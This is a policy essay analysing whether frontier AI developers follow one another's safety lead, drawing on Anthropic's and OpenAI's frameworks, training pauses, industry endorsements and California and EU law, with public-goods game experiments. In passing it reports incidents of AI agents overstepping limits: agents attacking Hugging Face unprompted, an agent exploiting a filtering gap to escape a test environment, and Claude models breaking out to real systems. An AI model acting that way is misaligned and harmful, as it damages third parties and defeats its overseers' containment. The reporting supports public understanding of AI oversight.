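In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and specified safeguards for each level. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the safeguards. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish similar frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs in 2025.

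The order in which the frameworks appeared fits Anthropic leading and the others following, but the rivals had other reasons to act. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and the evaluation group now called METR was promoting the same approach across the industry. Some of the frameworks would probably have appeared without Anthropic, though perhaps later or in a different form.

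In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks rivals come to copy a developer's responsible practices, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

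If Amodei is right that rivals copy Anthropic's practices to stop losing recruits, they could adopt a good deal of what it does without accepting it as a legitimate leader. They would be responding to the labour market, and might resent Anthropic while doing so. But Amodei gives no figures, and he is describing the success of his own strategy.

Rivals copied the idea of danger thresholds more readily than the promise to stop. Anthropic weakened its own promise in February 2026, when version 3 of its policy dropped the commitment to pause alone whenever its safeguards fell short. The new version also separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that the world might not be safer if one careful developer stopped while others carried on.

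The low-benefit volunteers in Yu and Kocher's experiment similarly became less willing to lead after others gave too little in return. A critic could say instead that Anthropic dropped its promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Either explanation fits the change, and a rival that already doubted Anthropic would have found the second easy to believe.

### Safeguards that depend on what competitors do

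Some developers have written conditional cooperation into their policies. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

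Google DeepMind also wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that some safeguards lose much of their value to society unless other developers apply them too. In October 2024, Anthropic had included its own escape clause, under which it might lower its requirements if another company passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk.

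OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses allow each company to do less if a rival does less, but do not oblige it to do more if a rival does more. Followers who copied the least generous of several leaders would behave the same way. A single careless developer could then weaken everyone's safeguards, while a careful one could not strengthen them in the same way.

The clauses show that the companies saw the value of their own safeguards as partly dependent on what others did, which makes any one company's example more fragile. They don't show that the companies reject one another's leadership, because a developer might respect a rival's example and still think restraint is pointless while a third company pushes ahead without it.

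In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that began the exchange of September 2026, Amodei (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. He argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, and that if they slowed further, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. So the leader also attaches a condition to its restraint, although the condition concerns a rival outside the group it is trying to lead.

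### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two developments as background. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. There was also early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack abilities in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. ABC News reported the pause in *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

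Anthropic had introduced this type of safety framework, and by 2026 a threshold in OpenAI's version was affecting how OpenAI trained its models. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for writing it, the framework was by then more than a public relations document.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. Five days earlier, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, an agent in a closed test environment had found a gap in the filtering of internet address look-ups and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company paused training, evaluation and any running of its newest models that involved tools, but ChatGPT and its paid services continued as normal.

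OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It also expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It resumed training on 1 October.

These pauses are an awkward test of leadership because OpenAI had strong reasons to stop whether or not anyone followed. Its agents had attacked another company, and it had just disclosed that agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. A company that stops to repair its containment protects the public, but it also protects itself from lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI therefore received a large part of the benefit from stopping, whereas a leader's contribution in laboratory experiments mainly benefits other people.

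Anthropic took some similar steps. 北京商报 reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken out of the test environment and reached real systems. Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. But the newspaper describes these measures as a response to Anthropic's own incidents, so the company may not have been following another developer's lead.

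Amodei responded to the incident more generously than a competitor needed to. He said it would be a mistake to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's failure, admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents, and argued that every leading developer should act as if the attack had happened to it. His two reasons for slowing down were the attack and the fact that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research. He did not explicitly cite OpenAI's pause as a reason or as an example to follow.

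There is little sign that competitors exploited the pauses. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), written on 19 August, gives a commentator's impression that the whole frontier seemed to have slowed, although the companies had no formal agreement. A rival would also have struggled to gain much from the second pause, which lasted less than two weeks from the incident to the restart and left OpenAI's products on sale. The first pause did not keep Astra off the market for long either, since OpenAI had launched it by 11 September.

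### Who was first to call for a slower pace?

The clearest case of a rival accepting Anthropic's lead came between the two pauses. On 12 September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan for the industry to improve its models more slowly.

- Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
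- Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and asked governments to make other companies match it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, emphasises that the access would be permanent. The second step required the other companies to take part and, for some forms of cooperation, a change in the law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors.

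The heads of three rival laboratories endorsed the essay within nine hours. The table is based on the account in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) and the text of Altman's post in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

| Executive | Time (US Eastern) | Response | Commitment in the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | About 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 12.30 p.m. | Agreed with Amodei on pacing and called the evaluator plan a "great idea" | To give evaluators the same access |
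| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 7 p.m. | Said the direction was correct but the details needed work | None |

Altman's post meets the first test of legitimacy better than anything else in these episodes. He named Amodei, praised a specific measure that Anthropic had already adopted, and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". Musk's three-word response is also notable because, as Berkowitz points out, he had conspicuously stayed out of earlier industry calls to slow down. But Musk promised nothing, and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, remarks that the response required no sacrifice from him.

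It is much less clear that Anthropic led on the broader question of pace. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Amodei used their phrase for his title and linked to their website. Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body that month, and Siegler notes that other AI leaders had endorsed it.

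OpenAI had also appealed for a slowdown before 12 September. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described these appeals three days before the essay appeared. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Altman wrote in his post that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

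OpenAI was already calling for a slowdown when the essay appeared, so Altman was not following Amodei in the way a follower in a laboratory experiment matches a leader's gift. On the evaluator commitment, however, Anthropic made a specific promise first, and OpenAI publicly matched it within hours.

### How much is an endorsement worth?

The executives had good reasons to endorse Amodei whatever they thought of him. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. Members of Congress were demanding action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced AI. Agreement was also good for business. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thought focusing on safety was worth the cost to keep up confidence in US companies.

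Suppose there is an even chance that a rival accepts Anthropic's right to lead. Suppose also that the rival has a 95% chance of endorsing the essay if it accepts that right, and an 80% chance if it doesn't, because of the political pressure. By Bayes' rule, an endorsement then raises the chance of acceptance only from 50% to about 54%.

Grech recounts that President Trump soon rejected the idea of pacing, and on 14 September called the whole premise a "sick conspiracy". By 17 September, according to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk had defended the position they had endorsed.

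Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of speaking up against the president if it accepts Anthropic's lead, and a 5% chance if it does not. Speaking up would have raised the 54% probability of acceptance to about 90%, while silence lowers it to about 43%. The inputs are invented, but the asymmetry is realistic. Silence is only weak evidence against acceptance, because many people who agree with a leader will not publicly oppose a president on the leader's behalf.

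Three days is also a short time to judge anyone on. Altman did not abandon the policy. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports his position that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. OpenAI announced its second pause in the same week that Trump told reporters the US would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI paused because of its own problems, so the pause was not a defence of Anthropic, but it suggests the president's hostility had not stopped OpenAI from slowing down when it saw a reason to.

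Berkowitz reports that Altman also ruled out selling OpenAI's shares to the public in 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This looks like a costly sign of commitment because a sale could have been valuable, but outsiders cannot tell how well it would have gone or whether OpenAI had other reasons to wait.

### Is safety leadership a way to win?

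Critics usually accuse Anthropic either of exaggerating the dangers of AI to make its products seem powerful or of regulatory capture. Regulatory capture here means obtaining rules that Anthropic can easily follow but smaller or slower competitors cannot.

In November 2025, a US senator alarmed by Anthropic's report of a cyberattack that used Claude drew a response on social media from Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Anthropic's rival Meta. LeCun told the senator, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He thought the aim was to regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta was then the best-known American company releasing such models, so it stood to lose from the rules he was attacking, although he had held similar views about AI risk for years.

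David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, had made the same charge a month earlier. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported an exemption in a Californian safety law for companies with revenue below $500 million. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups, but less of an answer to LeCun, whose company was far too large for the exemption.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying anything like that and called the claim an outrageous lie. Nvidia is a supplier, not a direct rival, but it sells more chips if AI companies do not slow down, and Amodei has long supported limits on selling those chips to China.

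By the time of the 2026 essay, the most direct accusations came from outside the rival laboratories. Sacks, who had left the government, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for legislation. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an attempt to influence the election. Trump objected that slowing down would help China.

Commentators disagreed about Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) granted that his concern might be genuine but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it asked everyone to slow down. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) went further and called existential risk Anthropic's marketing department. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending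 billions on a race to build the most capable models may not be the best sales pitch. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, however, saanyaojha rejected the idea that Amodei stokes fear to hold back competitors and saw a sense of obligation instead.

Anyone who calls Amodei's essays marketing has to explain why they are so optimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without argument, that things will go well if everyone does their job. A critic who finds Amodei too frightening and one who finds him too reassuring cannot both be describing the same sales technique, although a company could advertise both the power of its product and its own ability to control it.

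Karpf's point about timing is harder to answer, because if every company slows down by the same amount, the one in front stays in front. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A selfish leader would want a common limit as much as a sincere one, so asking for a limit is poor evidence of a leader's motives.

A company's unilateral actions are better evidence, because its rivals may not follow. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In November he wrote that it had begun working with embedded evaluators. But a company gives up less by acting alone if it expects a government to soon require the same of everyone. Anthropic had asked for such a requirement, and Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended similar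 steps across the industry. If OpenAI now admits evaluators, it could be keeping Altman's promise to match Anthropic or following the accord.

Altman has expressed a reservation about who should lead. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but warned against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. He did not accuse Anthropic of seeking that power. Still, shared standards would allow OpenAI to accept a standard proposed by a rival without letting that rival be the one to set it.

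### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not. The Next Web reported that the companies promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that it was too weak.

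This was the closest the rivals had come to a joint commitment with Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of Anthropic's standing with them, because even a rival that thoroughly distrusted Anthropic could have signed. A government convened the signatories, so OpenAI could sign without appearing to follow a competitor. The promise of outside testing resembles September's evaluator plan, except that the phrase "where appropriate" lets each company decide how much access to give.

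It is also unclear why Google did not sign. Hassabis had said in September that Amodei's essay pointed in the right direction, but two months later his company stayed out of a much weaker agreement. Google may have disliked the text, the host or the idea of signing without the US government. Meta's absence is more consistent with its earlier conduct, since it had not joined the September endorsements, but its absence alone does not show why it didn't sign.

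### Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's limits

Three weeks later, both companies made new proposals on the same day. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called the delay a precaution, not a response to any security incident. Anthropic would also experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable.

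The delay partly meets Sacks's challenge, since Anthropic acted before any law required it to, but it is a smaller sacrifice. If a company trained such a model every four months, 14 days would be about 12% of the cycle, and the company could use the model for other work in the meantime. Amodei calls the delay only a small first step towards a speed limit. He wants Congress to turn his principles into law but leave states free to go further in most areas. That is an odd request for a company seeking one convenient set of rules, though stricter state laws could also burden its rivals.

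Later that day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they want the laboratories to agree on these limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Altman and Brockman also described competition as a protection against concentrated power.

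The two essays have a lot in common, but OpenAI could hardly have written its own in a few hours as a reply. The companies seem to be converging on policy while each presents its own version, as one would expect from rivals that take the problem seriously and prefer not to be seen following each other.

Anthropic's delay is also a better test of rivals' restraint than OpenAI's short pauses were. It is longer, Anthropic announced it in advance, and it directly affects the next model. A competitor that wanted to use the time to catch up now knows it has until at least January.

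## Do the experimental results apply to competing AI developers?

Like the leader in a public goods game, a developer that delays training a model gives something up before its rivals choose, and they can see that it has done so. But the experiments have features that the AI industry lacks. The last column of the table gives the likely effect of each difference on the case for going first.

| Condition in most experiments | Does it hold for AI developers? | Effect on the case for going first |
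|---|---|---|
| Followers see exactly what the leader gives | For published policies, less so for daily practice | Weakens it |
| The leader knows no more than the followers | Often not | Strengthens it |
| The leader cannot take the gift back | For a delay already served, but not for a promise | Weakens it |
| Players are equals | No | Depends on who leads |
| The gift costs the leader something | Usually, but a good reputation may repay it | Mixed |
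| One player leads at a time | No | Mostly weakens it |
| The leader keeps its place in the group | No | Weakens it |

### What rivals can see and learn

Players in the laboratory see a leader's contribution on a screen and do not doubt it. AI developers can read one another's safety policies but cannot easily check whether staff follow them. Even regulators may know little. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on AI law, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A policy that rivals cannot check is more like a pledge than a contribution, and pledges raised contributions only slightly in Dannenberg's experiment. Placing outside evaluators inside companies would bring conditions closer to those in the laboratory, provided the evaluators can publish what they find.

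Rivals can also benefit from seeing how a leader does something. *Leadership and Climate Policy*, a theoretical paper, finds that whether a country's lead benefits itself or the world depends on how transparent its methods of cutting emissions are to followers. If an AI developer publishes an inexpensive way to contain its agents, rivals can contain theirs at lower cost. In the experiments, a leader's contribution doesn't make it cheaper for followers to contribute, so the results may understate the value of going first with a measure that others can reuse.

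A leading developer may also discover a danger before its rivals do. In the informed-donor experiment, most players followed a contribution because it was evidence about the return. Similarly, a company that stops training after its agents escape gives its rivals evidence that theirs might escape too. The informed donor's gift was believable because giving to a worthless cause would have lost the donor money. A developer that would benefit from a general slowdown, however, has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

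### Promises that the leader can withdraw

In the experiments, a leader cannot take tokens back during a round, but can give nothing in the next one. Similarly, a developer that delays training cannot recover the lost weeks. But it can withdraw a promise about future models, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause alone. Rivals have less reason to match a leader they expect to back out.

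One response is to go first in small steps. With a marginal return of 0.4, a leader who gives 20 tokens at once loses 12 if nobody follows, while one who gives 2 and waits loses only 1.2. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, studied this in a game where players could commit a little at a time. They reasoned that small commitments might help by protecting players from giving more than the rest of the group. Anthropic's experiment with waiting 14 days before using a new model for research is roughly such a step. Anthropic risks little by waiting, but for the same reason rivals learn little about how much it would give up.

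### Unequal companies

AI developers differ in revenue, computing power and how much they would lose from a serious accident. In *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel found that inequality made it harder for groups to coordinate in a climate game, and that the chance to make commitments helped.

Yu and Kocher's results suggest that the company with the most to gain from safety should go first, because it needs a much weaker response from the others to break even. In AI, this may be a company with a large business that an industry-wide accident would damage. But rich volunteers in the investment game received little credit for volunteering. Inequality may therefore make it easier for some companies to lead but make their example less persuasive.

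### When a reputation for safety pays

A laboratory leader earns nothing from looking generous. An AI developer may win customers and recruits by looking careful. Suppose this is worth b to the leader for every token it gives. An extra token then pays for itself if

m × (1 + (N − 1)r) + b > 1

where, as before, r is the amount each follower adds in response. With four players and a marginal return of 0.4, the break-even response is 0.5 if b is zero, but only about 0.33 if b is 0.2. If b is 0.6, the leader breaks even when nobody follows. A reputation for safety could therefore eliminate the leader's curse. From the leader's point of view, this strengthens the case for going first.

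Followers may be less influenced by a good example that costs the leader little. Van der Heijden and Moxnes tested this in *Leading by example to protect the environment*, using a public bad game, in which players choose how much to pollute and everybody suffers from the total. They varied the cost to a randomly chosen leader of setting a good example. Followers responded more to a given example when it cost the leader more, but leaders set better examples when the cost was lower.

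These two effects push the total in opposite directions. As an invented example, suppose an unpaid leader gives 10 tokens and each of three followers gives 0.5 tokens for every token the leader gives. If a reputational benefit makes the leader give 15, but followers give only 0.3 tokens for each of those, each follower's contribution falls from 5 tokens to 4.5. The total still rises, from 25 to 28.5, so a leader with mixed motives can inspire people less and still do more good. The experiment on paid leaders by Cappelen, Reme and colleagues suggests that this works only up to a point, since high pay did harm.

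Competition gives rivals another reason to follow. Suppose two companies each earn $5 million a year from customers who will all move to the safer company if there is one. If one spends $3 million a year on safety and the other spends nothing, the first is left with $7 million and the second with nothing. If the second matches the spending, each is left with $2 million. The second therefore gains by following even if it feels no goodwill towards the leader, and the public gets twice as much spending on safety.

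Both companies are now worse off than when neither spent anything. The leader's rival must take more than three years to match it for the leader to make more over five years than the $25 million it would otherwise have earned. So a company interested only in profit would start this race only if it expected its rivals to be slow or thought one of them was about to start first. Amodei's "Race to the Top" could work well for the public under these conditions, but a leader whose rivals quickly copy its good practices needs some motive besides profit.

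### When several companies claim to lead

Contributions in the Beijing experiment were lowest when every volunteer led, and some of those leaders may have been free riding on one another. This result weakens the case for going first in an industry where Anthropic and OpenAI both present themselves as leaders on safety.

The problem may be worse outside the laboratory, where contributions are not measured in a common unit such as tokens. Nobody can say exactly how a two-week pause compares with letting evaluators into the building, so each company can claim to lead on the measure that suits it, and a reluctant rival can copy whichever is easiest. But different measures may complement one another. If one company is better at containing agents and another at outside testing, each can lead on one and follow on the other. The public goods experiments cannot test this because they have only one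 shared account.

A chief executive also leads a team that competes with other teams. *Leadership and Communication in a Group Contest* reports an experiment in which groups competed for a prize. Some leaders set an example, while others decided how to divide the prize among their followers. Introducing leaders tended to increase what groups spent on the contest, except when the leaders of competing groups could communicate. For AI companies, spending more on the contest would mean a faster race. The result supports contact between rival chief executives, although antitrust law makes such contact risky if it leads to an agreement.

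### When holding back costs a company its place

A leader in these experiments who gives too much earns less in that round but starts the next with a full endowment. A developer that holds back may lose customers, staff and investors to a competitor, leaving it with fewer resources for the next round. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report in which officials in Brussels warned that fierce competition was pushing developers to release powerful models without enough safety testing.

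Suppose four players start with 20 tokens each, the marginal return is 0.4 and earnings carry over from round to round. One player, the leader, gives a quarter of its tokens each round and the others give nothing. After five rounds, the leader has 8.9 tokens and each of the others has 27.4. The leader's next gift would be 2.2 tokens, down from 5 in the first round, although it is still a quarter of what the leader has. If endowments were reset each round, as they are in most experiments, the leader would earn 17 tokens every round and could keep giving 5.

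Eichenseer finds that appointed leaders are usually no worse off than players in groups without a leader. This provides little reassurance for competing AI developers, because players in those experiments could not take over a leader's position by letting the leader make sacrifices.

An AI developer's restraint may also help the public less than a leader's gift does in the laboratory. A leader's token always adds to the shared account, and followers usually add something too. But if AI developers speed up when a rival slows down, r is negative. In a group of four, the leader's restraint achieves nothing overall if each of the three followers offsets a third of it.

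The duopoly model described earlier gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. With two more followers in that market, three companies respond to the leader. If the leader cuts its output by 4 units, each follower does best by producing 1 more unit, so total output falls by only 1 unit. The cut still helps if every company's output is equally dangerous, but it does harm if a unit from the followers is more than a third more dangerous than one from the leader.

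Anthropic's argument that stopping alone might not make the world safer roughly assumes that rivals would replace most of what the careful company gives up and would be considerably less careful. Neither is certain. For example, a rival short of computing power may be unable to speed up no matter what the leader does.

### Promising to act if others do

A developer can reduce the risk of losing its place by making its restraint conditional. Helland, Hovi and Sælen (2018) tested this kind of leadership in *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* to find out whether countries could make the Paris agreement more effective by including conditional promises in their climate targets. One leader and three followers played a public goods game that combined sequential and simultaneous moves.

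Helland and colleagues examined two factors, the credibility of the leader's promise and how much keeping it would affect the followers' welfare. Both could raise contributions from followers and from the group as a whole, but each had a significant effect only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts.

An example with the usual numbers shows why the first two factors matter. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, the marginal return is 0.4, and the leader promises to give 20 tokens if the followers give at least 10 on average. Two followers have given 10 each. If the third also gives 10, this costs that follower a net 6 tokens but brings in the leader's 20, which are worth 8 to the follower. Giving is therefore in the follower's own interest, but it would not be if the leader had promised only 5 tokens or if the follower doubted the promise.

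The condition about disproportionate gains is a problem for a developer that leads its rivals and would keep its lead in a common slowdown. The experiment suggests that a conditional offer would be more effective from a company that did not stand to gain more than the others, or from a leader that gave up part of its advantage. However, this is one laboratory study, and an effect that was not statistically significant may still exist.

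Hovi has since designed an experiment, described in *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment*, to compare this kind of leadership directly with leading by example. Groups of four play 16 rounds, and each member leads for four rounds in a row. Each group must contribute a total of 800 Danish kroner, half of the most it could give, which implies an endowment of 25 kroner per player per round. If a group falls short, its members risk losing all their savings, and the risk grows with the shortfall.

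In one treatment, the leader simply gives first. In two others, the leader makes a binding commitment about how much to give if the followers reach half of their endowment and how much if they do not. One of these treatments tests the followers' average gift, and the other tests their smallest gift. A fourth treatment has no leader. Hovi's description includes no results, but the difference between the two tests is relevant to AI. If the followers give 20, 20 and nothing, their average of 13.3 kroner passes the first test, but the gift of nothing fails the second. OpenAI's clause about adjusting its safeguards resembles the second test, because one careless company can trigger it.

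An unconditional first move may also weaken a party's position in later negotiations. *To Commit or not to Commit* (2014), a bargaining study unrelated to the duopoly paper of the same name, tests a model by Konrad and Thum in which two parties negotiate over a public good and neither knows what contributing costs the other. If one party commits itself beforehand, they are less likely to reach an agreement, possibly because that party has less left to offer in exchange. Voluntary agreements can also fail, as Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025) report in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*.

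Individual people represented countries in all of these laboratory games. A company must consider its shareholders, employees and competitors, and may take months to respond to a move that a player could match in seconds.

### What do California and the EU require?

To appoint a leader in this industry, a law or regulator would have to make one or more companies act before the others. A regulator could, for example, order the developer of the most capable model to admit outside evaluators a year before its rivals had to. California and the EU instead impose duties on every company above a threshold.

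California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), all of them must publish a report on each model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and disclose their risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. The law, available in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

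The law largely lets companies decide what their safeguards contain. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that California has no safety standard that a model must meet before release. A newer law, SB 813, creates government-approved auditors, but developers do not have to use them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification and auditors embedded in companies. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

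In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) attribute the adoption of similar frameworks in New York and Illinois partly to California's example. In this sense, California is a volunteer leader among states. But its law may not last in its present form. In June, two members of Congress circulated a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). At the end of November, the privacy group EPIC was still contesting federal attempts to displace these laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

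The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Companies whose models pose systemic risks must also assess and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

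Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the law. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the law and, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, demonstrate their compliance by other means.

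Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents and what they had changed in response. The Commission singled out these two companies because of the incidents, not to have them set an example for the rest. Campaigners complain that the strictest duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations.

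### Why a duty on every large company is not leadership

When the same duty applies to everyone, nobody gives first to set an example. In the usual four-player game, if a rule makes every player give 10 tokens, each earns 26. If the rule applies to only one player and the others give nothing, that player earns 14 and the others earn 24 each. A common duty binds free riders as well as conditional cooperators, and no covered company falls behind another by obeying. Among the experiments described earlier, the closest comparison is the fine in Dal Bó and colleagues' voting experiment, which applied to every member of a group.

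A shared duty can still make voluntary leadership easier. SB 53 lets each large developer write its own framework, so a company can promise more than its rivals. But it must make the promise public, and the state can fine it for breaking that promise. The law therefore gives companies some of the visibility and commitment that leaders in the experiments have automatically. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandatory transparency, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

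Enforcement may also make companies promise less, because a developer that expects a fine for missing an ambitious target can set a modest one. The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company subject to it, so reputation and investors' reactions may matter more than the fine.

A company actually required to go first could not be accused of volunteering for publicity, but its rivals would learn nothing about its intentions from its lead. The experiments on appointed leaders suggest that rivals would copy part of what it did and receive most of the benefit. In AI, they might also take some of its customers. The company would therefore have good reason to demand compensation, challenge the order in court or move the work elsewhere. A leader in an experiment can only decide how much to give.
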